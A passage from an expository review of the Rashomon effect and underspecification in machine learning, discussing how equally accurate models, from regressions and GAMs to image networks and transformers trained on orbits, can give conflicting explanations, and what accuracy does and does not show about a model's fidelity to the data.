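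This kind of noise can't explain Bensmail's main result. For logistic regression, SHAP as Bensmail used it always gives the same explanation for the same model, and the link between the grid and the report was almost as strong with SHAP as with LIME. For the radiation models, Bensmail tested this directly and found that almost all the disagreement came from the models. Explaining the same refit on two separate groups of 40 patients gave lists that shared about 47 of 50 genes, while explaining two refits on the same 40 patients gave lists that shared about 10.

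Müller and colleagues also dealt with sampling noise, by increasing the number of samples until the explanations stabilized. They found that the default sample settings in a popular package were too low for many of their networks. Sharma and colleagues used 50 background cases and averaged SHAP values over 100 test cases for each model. Averaging removes much of the noise, though what remained could have moved an input in or out of the top three when inputs had similar SHAP values. Noise is unlikely to explain the results on datasets where almost every better model dropped the same input from the top three.

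### What makes disagreement common or rare

Redundancy among the inputs has the clearest effect on how much equally accurate models disagree. In simulations by Sharma and colleagues, importance could shift between two correlated inputs without loss of accuracy, but this became harder as noise reduced the information the inputs shared. They conclude that if the inputs were completely independent, any change in the SHAP values would also change accuracy.

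When inputs are independent, a model whose score is close to the best possible can't have large errors in its coefficients, but it may still get the order of inputs with similar effects wrong. Suppose two such inputs, each with variance 1, have true coefficients of 0.50 and 0.48. A model that gives both a coefficient of 0.49 has a squared error only 0.0002 above the minimum.

Bensmail ran a comparable test with two copies of one signal. The first copy's share of the credit ranged from 5 to 98 percent across groups of models. When the two inputs were independent and the outcome required both, the explanations were much the same across all the models. In the real gene data, Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them. The explanations became almost identical, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points. This suggests that correlation caused the disagreement,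 but the replacement also discarded most of the detail in the data, which might have produced agreement by itself.

A wider tolerance admits more models and usually increases disagreement. Hackability rose with tolerance for both AutoGluon and H2O. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that on image datasets, where the models differed only in random aspects of training, the overlap between explanations barely changed as the tolerance widened. The models closest to the best already disagreed about as much as the rest, so a tighter tolerance would not have made their explanations more similar.

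The number of near-equal models varies widely between datasets. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) lists one near-equal decision tree for a bank dataset, 4,800 for customer churn and more than 3.5 million for a dataset called Jannis. If there is only one such tree, trees can't disagree at that tolerance, though another kind of model might still contradict it. A large count doesn't establish substantial disagreement, since millions of trees could differ only in details. In the image experiments, changing the starting weights produced fewer near-equal models than other random changes did, but the explanations from those models overlapped less.

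Combining several families of model doesn't necessarily increase the conflict. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares models of nearly equal accuracy from one family, small decision trees, with a mixed set from several families. Among the trees, the importance of two yes-or-no inputs about a person's priors ranged from none to the highest of any input. Most trees gave one of these inputs, "priors..0", either almost no importance or almost the maximum, while most models in the mixed set gave it a middling value. If both inputs come from the same count of prior offences, as their names suggest, they are partly redundant, so a small tree that splits on one gains little from also splitting on the other, whereas larger models can use both.

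The trees also tended to be less accurate than the models in the mixed set, so some of their extra disagreement came with lower accuracy. Similarly, AutoGluon's near-equal models covered more algorithms than H2O's but agreed more about the leading inputs. On Bensmail's tumour data, boosted trees that differed only in their random seeds gave nearly the same explanation. Their reliable genes included 13 of the 16 genes typical of the strong-penalty regressions and neither of the two typical of the weak-penalty ones. This makes the strong-penalty list less likely to be merely a product of the penalty, though the two methods could still share an error.

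A user can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its account of the data is stable. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compares the accuracy of many methods with the stability of their importance rankings. None of the classification methods gave significantly more stable rankings on the datasets where it predicted more accurately. In the regression tests, even stable predictions did not imply stable rankings. On one dataset, Riboflavin, the more accurate methods also tended to give more stable rankings, but only because neural networks did very badly on both measures.

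## Is higher accuracy still evidence that a model has the data right?

A more accurate model may still deserve more trust than a less accurate one, even though equally accurate models can give conflicting accounts. The classic argument for trusting accuracy comes from Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which also named the Rashomon effect. In its account, nature is a box that turns inputs into outcomes, and a model is a second box. If both receive the same case, the distance between their outputs measures how well the model emulates nature.

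Breiman was arguing against the way most statisticians worked at the time. They chose the form of a model in advance, often a linear or logistic regression, checked it with goodness-of-fit tests and plots of the errors, and then drew conclusions from the coefficients. Those conclusions describe the model, and they apply to nature only if the model emulates nature well. The usual checks were bad at detecting when it didn't. In a simulation with seven inputs, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. The tests also give only a yes or a no, so they can't rank the many models that may pass, whereas error on unseen cases puts all the models on one scale.

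Breiman advises seeking accuracy first, however complicated the model has to be, and then trying to understand why it predicts well. He adds that weak accuracy can lead to questionable conclusions, and that a model only slightly better than a baseline guess deserves little trust.

A correct model can still score low if the outcome is mostly noise. Suppose an outcome equals 0.05 times an input plus noise, and the input and noise each have variance 1. The exactly correct formula then explains only about 0.25 percent of the variation in the outcome. A low score is therefore evidence against a model only if another model with the same inputs scores clearly higher.

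### The hepatitis patients

Breiman supports the argument with two medical examples and one from genetics. The first has such a rival. It concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 inputs for each. Error rates come from 100 random splits, each holding out a tenth of the patients:

| Model | Inputs used | Error rate | Equivalent errors in 155 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% | 32 |
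| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

The full regression relied most on inputs 7 and 11, judged by the size of its coefficients relative to their standard errors. The full forest relied most on inputs 12 and 17, judged by shuffling each input in turn. A regression on only 7 and 11 did worse than predicting that everyone would survive, while a forest with only input 12, or only input 17, did nearly as well as the full forest. So the forest, the more accurate model, gave the better account of which inputs help to predict death.

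The evidence is weaker than it looks in percentages, because the forest classifies about eight more patients correctly than the full regression. Repeating the split 100 times averages out the chance effects of the split, but not of which 155 people were in the study. If the forest corrected 14 of the regression's mistakes and made 6 new ones, the gain of 8 would be only 1.8 standard errors.

The table also shows that the regression's simple form wasn't its main problem. The regression made fewer errors with input 12 alone than with all 19 inputs, and only about two more than the forest that used the same input. Nineteen coefficients were probably too many to estimate from 155 patients. Breiman also found that the forest's predicted risk changed almost linearly with inputs 12 and 17. The example therefore supports preferring a more accurate model, but gives little reason to think that only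 a complicated model could have described the data better.

Accuracy also gave no basis for choosing between inputs 12 and 17, which are highly correlated. A forest had the same error rate with either one, and using both gave no improvement. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Brad Efron described an earlier analysis of the same patients that he had done with Persi Diaconis. When they repeatedly resampled the patients, one or other of these inputs counted as important 60 percent of the time, hardly more than the 59 percent for input 19. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important". Breiman replied that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

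The other two examples don test the claim about accuracy. One random forest misclassified 28 percent of 345 liver patients and separated those labelled as severe cases into two groups with different blood test results. Another ranked 4,682 genes using 81 lymphoma samples, with a low error rate. Breiman doesn't report what a less accurate model would have concluded in either case. The examples show that a user can get interesting information out of a black box, but they can't show that the information was right, because nobody knew the true patterns.

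### One paper, two claims

The Rashomon effect is named after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Breiman illustrates it with linear regressions that use five inputs out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting regressions usually have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Three sample equations with errors this close use fourteen different inputs between them. Only $x_8$ appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third.

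Other algorithms behave the same way. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Removing 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree that was almost as accurate.

These findings fit the argument for accuracy better than they first appear to. Breiman uses multiplicity mainly to criticize statisticians who accept any model that passes a test of fit, since two statisticians could accept models with opposite implications. Scoring models on unseen cases rules out many of them. For those that remain, Breiman proposes aggregation, or averaging many competing models instead of choosing one. In his supporting example, Arena and colleagues used logistic regressions, cut from 15 inputs to 4, to predict which chemicals were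 toxic. The average of many such regressions, each fitted to a random resample of the data, was more accurate and more stable than a single one.

Averaging helps accuracy for a simple reason. Let $\bar f$ be the average of $K$ models and $R$ the average squared error, as before. Then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac1K\sum_k R(f_k) - \frac1K\sum_k E\big[(f_k-\bar f)^2\big]$$

An average of several models has a lower error than its typical member, by exactly the amount that the members disagree. In the earlier example with two inputs correlated at 0.99, one model used only $x_1$, the other used only $x_2$, and each had an error of 1.005. Their average, $0.4975x_1 + 0.4975x_2$, has an error of 1.00002 and coefficients close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.5, so averaging improves fidelity as well as accuracy in this case.

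Averaging works here because the truth happens to lie midway between the two models. Suppose instead that the outcome were $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no effect of its own. The $x_1$-only model would then be exactly right, but the average would be $0.5x_1 + 0.495x_2$, which attributes about half the effect to an input that has none. Its error would be 1.005, only slightly higher than the correct model's. The result also depends on which models are averaged, just as Bensmail's gene lists depended on the tuning grid. Breiman calls aggregation only "one possible fix" and says the problem needs serious attention.

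### Predicting well and being true

Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination of theory by evidence, meaning that the available evidence fits several theories that contradict each other. Sometimes more evidence of the same kind would show which theory is right, as it would for the two inputs correlated at 0.99, but no amount would help where one input is always the absolute value of another.

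Curve fitting is a standard example, because many curves pass close to any finite set of points. On the traditional view, the data can't determine the form of the curve, and the choice has to come from simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...*, argue that a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gives the data a larger role. For a family of curves with $k$ adjustable numbers, Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy is, up to scale,

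$$\log L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability (or, for continuous outcomes, the probability density) that the best-fitting curve in the family assigns to the observed outcomes. An extra coefficient always improves the fit, but it improves the estimate only if it raises $\log L$ by more than 1.

The criterion estimates a model's accuracy, not whether the model is true. In the earlier example of an independent input with a true coefficient of 0.05, with $n$ cases and a known noise variance of 1, including the input raises $\log L$ by an average of $(0.0025n + 1)/2$. At 200 cases that is 0.75, less than the 1 needed to justify another coefficient, so on average the criterion favours leaving out an input that has an effect. A researcher could therefore use the criterion correctly and still choose a model known to be false. The break-even point is 400 cases, as in Shmueli's analysis.

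Forster and Sober also identified the sub-family problem. Someone could take the best-fitting curve from a very flexible family and call it a family of its own, with nothing left to adjust. Then $k$ is 0, the fit is unchanged, and the curve scores better than the family it came from. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* traces the problem to comparing models that nobody had a reason to consider before seeing the data. On this view, trading fit against simplicity works only among models that there was some independent reason to consider. An analyst who searches for the best four inputs out of fifteen and then counts only four coefficients makes a similar mistake.

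Scoring a model on held-out cases avoids this problem, which counts in favour of accuracy. Many philosophers hold that a theory gains more support from predicting evidence than from accommodating evidence its makers already used. According to *State of the field*, a review of this debate, the difference depends roughly on whether scientists considered the evidence when they built the theory, not on when it came to light. An untouched test set meets that standard. But two models that score equally well on it gain equal support, even if their curves conflict. And if an analyst compares hundreds of models on the same test cases and keeps the best one, those cases have helped to build the model.

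### Evidence from outside the model

A test set normally comes from the same source as the training data. In another comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for different conditions, such as how many cancers would occur if doctors cut X-ray use by a tenth. Breiman agreed, and accepted that building the model then requires subject knowledge. Kass (2021) argues in *The Two Cultures* that testing on held-out data assumes the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. Kass considers this assumption appropriate in many business and policy settings but very strange in most of science. Lasting scientific results are ones that researchers confirm in a variety of related situations, often with different instruments or experiments.

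Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives an account of what this outside evidence has to do, with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as the main example. Two kinds of actor live on a grid, and an actor moves to the nearest free space if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The grid ends up segregated, although every actor would accept being in a local minority. The rule is so simple that Schelling ran it with coins on a checkerboard. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any actual city. Researchers found limited evidence for that only years later.

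Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it, rather than complexity or opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model. If so, the readability of a GAM helps less than it seems to. Anyone can see from a race curve how the model uses race, just as anyone can follow Schelling's rule, but that doesn't show that the curve is right about defendants.

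A predictive model differs from Schelling's checkerboard because it is fitted to records of the people it describes, whereas Schelling did not fit the checkerboard to records of any city. The predictive model's accuracy on unseen cases is therefore already some evidence of a link, at least for associations within that population. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) replies to Sullivan by treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without representing the mechanism behind them. Claiming that a model describes regularities is more modest than claiming that it represents a mechanism, so accuracy can support more of the claim.

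For claims about things that nobody recorded, accuracy gives out altogether. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out the argument formally. Let $o$ stand for everything observed, including the outcomes used for scoring, and $z$ for something hidden. Any proposed relation $q(z \mid o)$ between them gives a joint distribution

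$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

Summing over $z$ gives $p(o)$ for any $q$. Infinitely many accounts of the hidden part therefore fit the observations perfectly, and the data give no basis for choosing among them, even to someone who knows $p(o)$ exactly.

For example, suppose arrest records show a re-arrest rate of 50 percent in one group and 40 percent in another, and that police arrest only people who have reoffended. Perhaps 80 percent of both groups reoffend, and police catch 62.5 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 50 percent in the second. Or perhaps police catch 80 percent of reoffenders in both groups, and the reoffending rates are 62.5 and 50 percent. Any model that predicts arrests gets the same score either way, so the score can't show whether the gap is due entirely to policing or entirely to reoffending.

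Outside evidence can narrow the possibilities. If surveys established that police catch between 50 and 80 percent of reoffenders in the first group, its reoffending rate would be between 62.5 and 100 percent. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution that knows only such a range should ask whether its intended action would be justified across all of it. They also give software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina as an example where high accuracy is good evidence that a model detects what its makers say it does, because the disease has visible signs and ophthalmologists supplied the reference diagnoses. High accuracy does not settle whether the software should guide treatment in a given clinic.

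More cases would reveal the probability of a recorded arrest given the recorded inputs, wherever cases with those inputs occur, so the identification argument doesn't make data fidelity unknowable. But it does rule out using accuracy to infer offending, diligence, intelligence or anything else the records don't contain from the records.

### What happens when the truth is known

Experiments can partly answer whether more accurate models tend to have better curves. Liu and Udell (2020) studied this question in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, using 25 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They lowered accuracy by training on smaller and smaller shares of the data, refitted each method on 200 resamples at every size, and compared the resulting rankings of the inputs.

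The feature rankings improved as the models became more accurate. SHAP applied to boosted trees gave the best rankings when the models predicted poorly, but comparing the sizes of logistic regression coefficients gave the best overall rankings when they predicted well. Liu and Udell conclude that when several methods are highly accurate, a simpler one may give better interpretations.

But "quality" here means consistency. The true rankings were unknown, so the two measures were how much the rankings differed between resamples and how often a method produced its own most common top three. The second is an upper limit on how often the method gets the true top three, because no ranking can appear more often than the most common one. A method that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score on both measures. Rigid models have an advantage on such measures. Logistic regression,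 the most consistent method here at high accuracy, had the lowest worst-case fidelity of the six main algorithms in the 2021 study of GAMs. The link with accuracy is also hard to interpret, because training on fewer cases makes rankings less stable and predictions worse.

In *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) avoided these problems by generating data from twelve known formulas, some smooth and some with jumps. They fitted boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to 50,000 or 500,000 cases, repeated each fit on ten fresh datasets, and compared the models' partial dependence plots with the true ones.

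Some of the results support treating accuracy as evidence. Neural networks generally predicted better than boosted trees when the true relationship was smooth, and they also recovered smooth curves better. Boosted trees did better at both when the relationship had jumps. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would often have picked the one with the better curves. For continuous outcomes, random forests usually had clearly higher squared error than the other two, and their curves were the worst.

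With yes-or-no outcomes, the AUC was a much weaker sign that a model's curves were wrong. Random forests lost only a modest amount of AUC, but their curves were still consistently the furthest from the truth. One fault was that the low values on their curves were too high and the high values too low. Liu and colleagues explain that a forest averages the predictions of many trees, which pulls its probabilities away from 0 and 1. The AUC depends only on the order of cases, so it was poorly suited to detecting this fault.

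A similar gap between score and curve appeared when Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between inputs from 0 to 0.5. The AUCs changed little and in no consistent direction, but the recovered curves moved further from the true ones. Recovery also depended on an input's importance. In one set of formulas, three groups of inputs contributed 60, 30 and 10 percent of the total importance, and the curves were best for the first group and worst for the last. A model's overall score mostly reflects how well it captures its strongest inputs, so a high score is less reassuring when the user's question is about a weak input, as race may be in the COMPAS file.

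More data reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and some curves were biased even when the inputs were uncorrelated. These results come from simulations with only continuous inputs, and Liu and colleagues did not fit any GAMs. They also suspect that their tuning made the forests' trees too shallow, so the results may make forests look worse than they generally are.

### Equal scores in a region with no data

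A model's curve matters most where there is no data to check it against, and two models can behave very differently there. Dimitriadis and colleagues, whose spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in regions removed from the training data, report some extreme cases. They measure accuracy with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

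| Dataset | Spline, ordinary test | LightGBM, ordinary test | Spline, unseen region | LightGBM, unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| Bias-correction-r | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| cpu-act | 0.985 | 0.984 | −111.1 | −5.7 |

The ordinary scores are nearly tied on all three datasets, so a user could not have predicted from them how the models would compare in the unseen region. There, the spline model is far better on the first dataset and far worse on the other two.

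The main result, a smaller loss for the spline model ($p = 0.006$), is based on 22 of the 40 datasets for which Dimitriadis and colleagues created unseen regions. They dropped the others because both models failed there, both succeeded, or neither could predict the data in the first place. The spline model had the smaller loss on 18 of the 22. Its average advantage was 0.25 in $R^2$, but two datasets account for more than 60 percent of the total advantage, and the median is 0.12. A t-test on the same 22 datasets gives a weaker result, $p = 0.023$.

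The result depends more on which datasets were excluded than on the choice of test. The researchers dropped cpu-act because both models scored below 0 in the unseen region, but the spline model scored so much lower that including this one dataset would reverse which model did better on average. So the spline model usually predicted better where there was a gap in the data, but occasionally failed very badly.

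This complicates the case against smooth models. Chang and colleagues found that Spline could have a good AUC but poor curves, mostly when the true curves had jumps, whereas here smoothness seems to help a model extend a pattern across a gap. The two studies don't contradict each other, though. LightGBM isn't additive, and the spline model includes terms for pairs of inputs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of smoothness from that of a more restricted structure. It is also weak evidence about whether a spline GAM or a tree-based GAM has better curves. The way Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the regions may also have affected the result. For most datasets, they searched for regions where a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the outcomes of similar cases, predicted poorly. Trees also predict from averages of past outcomes, so regions that are hard for one may tend to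 be hard for the other.

### What a difference in scores rules out

A clear gap in accuracy does prove something about the model that loses. No model can beat the best possible predictor $f^*$, so if model $g$ has a lower squared error than model $f$, the excess-error identity gives

$$E\big[(f-f^*)^2\big] = R(f)-R(f^*) \ge R(f)-R(g)$$

The less accurate model's predictions therefore differ from the best possible ones by at least the square root of the gap in squared error, in root-mean-square terms. In Di Cecco's comparison on the strength of concrete, the tree-based GAM had a squared error of 32 and the best fully additive neural model had 48. Taken at face value, the gap of 16 means that the neural model's predictions miss the best possible ones by at least 4 units. We can conclude this without knowing the true pattern. This is the sound part of Breiman's argument, and it explains why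 the hepatitis regression was a poor guide, if it really was less accurate.

The inequality does not show how much of the winning tree-based GAM's error of 32 is excess error. It also does not show which of the loser's curves are wrong, since a miss of 4 units could come from one badly wrong curve or several slightly wrong ones.

The bound shrinks as the gap shrinks. For predicting the age of abalone, the gap between the same two methods was smaller than the variation between runs, so the real gap could be zero and we can't rule out either model. Likewise, at least one of the COMPAS race curves from EBM-BF and Spline is wrong, but the scores are no reason to reject either.

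## Does the same gap appear in neural networks and large models?

A neural network has no equivalent of a GAM's race curve, which shows exactly how the model uses race. The network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, often with millions of weights, and the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Researchers therefore have to infer indirectly what it has learned. They can compute attributions, such as SHAP values, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. They can also test the network on data that differ from its training data in a chosen way, or train it a little further on a new task and see what it learns easily.

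### Networks that differ only in a random seed

The founding study of this problem in deep learning is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary held-out data, even when the training data and type of model stay the same.

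They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the best-scoring model has to rely on a misleading cue. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied on the ink. All well-trained models should share this kind of defect. If models trained in the same way fail in different ways, the ordinary score must not have been enough to choose between them.

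To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The team then tested them on the same kind of photographs with artificial damage at the strongest setting, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings. They repeated the tests with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first trained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracy rates in percent, with standard deviations across copies in brackets:

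| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on pixelated images ranged from about 15 to 25 percent within two standard deviations of the average. The larger network was much more accurate on damaged images, but its copies still varied far more on those images than on the ordinary test.

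A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how well it would handle damaged ones. This is unsurprising, because the copies' accuracy on ordinary images varied about as much as it would by chance alone (p = 0.20). Their accuracy on ObjectNet varied more than chance alone would plausibly produce (p = 0.002). On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images.

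So networks with tied scores had learned different patterns, as the COMPAS models had. But the COMPAS curves differ for people like those in the file, whereas the networks differ most on images unlike those they were trained on. A network that fails on heavily pixelated photographs may still describe the population of ordinary ones accurately. The result is closer to the comparison of the spline model and LightGBM in regions without data.

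D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a setting closer to practice. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in a random element of training, and tested them on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. The networks' AUC varied more on these images than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth. The evidence from skin photographs was weaker. Accuracy varied between networks within some skin types, but the result was not easily explained by chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and the team calls these tests exploratory.

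### X-ray detectors that relied on the wrong cues

COVID-19 detectors became a well-known example of models relying on misleading cues. Several early projects took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources then helps a model separate the classes, including the style of the markers that label the patient's left and right sides.

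On new images from the same sources, the networks had an AUC of 0.992. On images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, their AUC was 0.76, so they lost about half their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset. Simpler models did no better at outside hospitals. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

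DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual images. Giving a negative X-ray the side marker from a positive one raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to an even chance. Only about 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the prediction more. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.5, but the predicted probability stayed below 1 percent. An edit can therefore clearly affect a network's output without changing its decision.

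These networks misdescribed the disease, but they may have described their data correctly, because the style of the marker was associated with the diagnosis in the training file. The mismatch was between the data and the world, like the one between arrests and offences in the COMPAS file, and no test on a random share of the same file could have revealed it.

An outside test can also miss a misleading cue if the cue works on the outside data too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, at the outside hospitals as well as the original ones. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but the drop in AUC can't establish the exact share, because real signs of disease may also look different on other equipment.

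Later researchers have searched for such cues more systematically. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect particular cues. The networks detected differences in image sharpness and contrast between the classes in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the cues that researchers think to test. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named learning from such cues as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found no clinically viable models.

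### Testing what a model learns next

Tests on shifted data show where a model fails, but not what it has learned instead. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated what a model had learned by giving it further training. They first trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

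The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, a few quantities determine what happens next: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Together these make up the system's state. A model that has learned the theory should find it easy to learn new tasks that depend on the state. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

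1. Choose a theory, and a rule that gives the state for any input.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output is a different invented function of the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the model a little further on each dataset.
4. Have all 100 copies predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the copies, and inputs with different states get different ones.

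For a theory with a limited number of states and yes-or-no outputs, the last step gives two scores:

$$R = P\big(m_D(X)=m_D(X') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$D = 1-P\big(m_D(X)=m_D(X') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Here $m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$, and $X$ and $X'$ are two random inputs. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because one that always gave the same answer would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

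For the orbits, where the states are continuous, they compared the transformer with a simple model that received the true state. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to predict the force of gravity directly, using examples of the true force. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. With a simple method that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

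These formulas are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the transformer had learned five other laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

The comparison with the simple method is also somewhat unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer could barely infer the mass from the positions, while the simple method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force readings from each test orbit in the training data. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and again got a wrong law, so missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

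They also ran the probe on five types of network that had learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello. At least 99 percent of the networks' top choices were legal, but the networks' probe scores were mediocre. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense, because a network can choose a legal next move without telling such boards apart.

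The Othello results also raise a doubt about the probe. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores were better at learning new tasks about the board, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but these figures omit the sign. Recalculated from the paper's tables, the correlations between the combined probe score, $R/(1-D)$, and accuracy on the three tasks are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with better combined scores therefore tended to do worse on the new tasks, and the correlations remain negative when the most extreme network is excluded.

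The difficulty is clearest in the transformer, which scored 0.71 on $R$ and 0.84 on $D$ before training, and 0.70 and 0.62 after training on games. Yet the trained version learned to judge which player had more tiles with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. A poor probe score therefore doesn't mean a model has learned nothing useful about the underlying state. The failure to predict forces is more direct evidence than the probe score.

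Vafa and colleagues also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five orbits and ten force readings per orbit. Their predictions of the remaining forces were mostly poor. The instructions did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem even though they could state Newton's law. All three are now well behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

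### Kepler or Newton?

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from choices in the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. In the released model, the best linear fit of position from the learned codes had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network whose representation of space is this distorted can't calculate distance, and so can't calculate gravity.

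This can't be the full explanation. The same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have kept precise information about them in some form. And when Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers in a simplified simulation of one planet orbiting a fixed sun, the network still did not learn Newton's account.

The difference came from how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces some quantity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian, after Kepler's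 description of orbits as ellipses and Newton's explanation of them by forces.

The Keplerian network also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represents the force less clearly. Both networks describe the data correctly, since a single planet around a fixed sun does move in an ellipse, so this isn't a case of low data fidelity. But only the Newtonian network seems to represent the cause, and Liu and colleagues speculate that it would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

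The reply does not fully answer the original challenge. Over short steps, Newton's theory needs only the last two positions to predict the next one, so limiting the network to two positions builds in much of the answer. Linear probes also show only that a network contains information about a quantity, not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had designed their own probe to avoid that weakness. Liu and colleagues add that a researcher must already know which quantity to look for, which limits the method's usefulness for discovering unknown laws.

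### Identical behaviour, different attributions

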